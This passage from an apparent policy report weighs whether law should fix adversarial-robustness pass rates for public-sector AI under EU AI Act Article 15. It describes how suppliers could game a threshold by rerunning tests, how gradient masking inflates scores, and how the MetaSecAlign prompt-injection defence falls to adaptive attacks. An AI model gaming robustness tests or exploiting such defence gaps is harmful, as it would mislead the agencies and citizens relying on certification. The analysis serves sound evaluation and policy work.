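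Regulators can see more than buyers can. For some systems, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and access the system and its records, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. These include systems that run on the same provider's general-purpose model, such as a company's chatbot built on its own language model. But access to records helps only if the provider ran a relevant test and kept the results.

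Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet, so no enforcement cases show what a regulator would accept. Evidence from elsewhere is thin. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, write that standard government procurement assesses cost, a supplier's stability and its performance of the contract, but not adversarial robustness. This is plausible, but they reviewed published literature and didn't audit any contracts, so they haven't measured how common the weakness is.

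Public records show that a government AI system exists, and sometimes that it was tested, but not how hard the testers tried to break it. The British government's description of GOV.UK Chat omits the success rates from its jailbreak tests, and many entries in the US federal inventory don't describe how the system was developed or how testers attacked it.

### Should the law set a pass rate?

A legal minimum would help agencies compare suppliers' bids if the rule also specified the test. The results for the invented fraud model can be reported as five different percentages between 25 and 69.6, so a rule that set the minimum at 60 percent would have to specify the denominator, the attacks and the perturbation budget.

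A numerical minimum is also easier to enforce. To penalise a supplier under Article 15 as it stands, an authority would have to show that the level of cybersecurity wasn't "appropriate", and the supplier could find experts to disagree. With a fixed minimum, the argument would be about whether the supplier ran the test correctly. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, suggest that evidence of robustness could support procurement rules and third-party certification. The survey also concludes that current evaluations don't adequately reflect the risks of real use, which is a reason to be careful about writing them into law.

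Suppliers could also game a threshold. Suppose the law requires a system to pass 95 of 100 randomly drawn attacks, and a supplier's system has a true pass rate of 93 percent. It will reach 95 by luck about 29 percent of the time. If the supplier can repeat the test on five fresh samples and submit only the best result, its chance of qualifying is

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁵ ≈ 0.82

An independent laboratory that ran the test once, or a duty to report every run, would stop this particular trick.

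Some gaming would be harder to detect and might not be deliberate. Talluri describes work by Li and colleagues on TRADES, an established form of adversarial training. With certain settings, TRADES causes gradient masking, which inflates the model's score. A developer who tries many settings and keeps whichever scores best on the required test could select for this fault without knowing it.

False assurance is the more serious problem for language models. MetaSecAlign, the defence against prompt injection mentioned earlier, would have met a legal limit of 5 percent on the success rate of ready-made attacks, but adaptive attacks nearly always succeed against it. An agency might then have trusted it with citizens' files. It is also unknown how officials would interpret a certificate of compliance, as Talluri reviewed nine sources and found no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness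 reports.

The case for a threshold is strongest where testers already agree on what to measure. Liveness detection has two standard error rates and recognised types of attack, and the US Department of Homeland Security has set limits on both rates in its tests. Those limits were goals for a test programme, not conditions for selling a product, but a law could use the same measures. To stay useful, the legally required tests would need to include secret attacks and regularly add new types, such as injected video.

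It is too early to set a fixed limit on the success rate of prompt injection attacks, because that rate depends heavily on the attacker's skill and effort. A rule could instead require adaptive attacks by people who didn't build the defence. It could also require a report to the buyer that gives the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the success rate for each harmful goal. This rule would be harder to enforce than a single number, but a supplier couldn't satisfy it by passing an old set of prompts.
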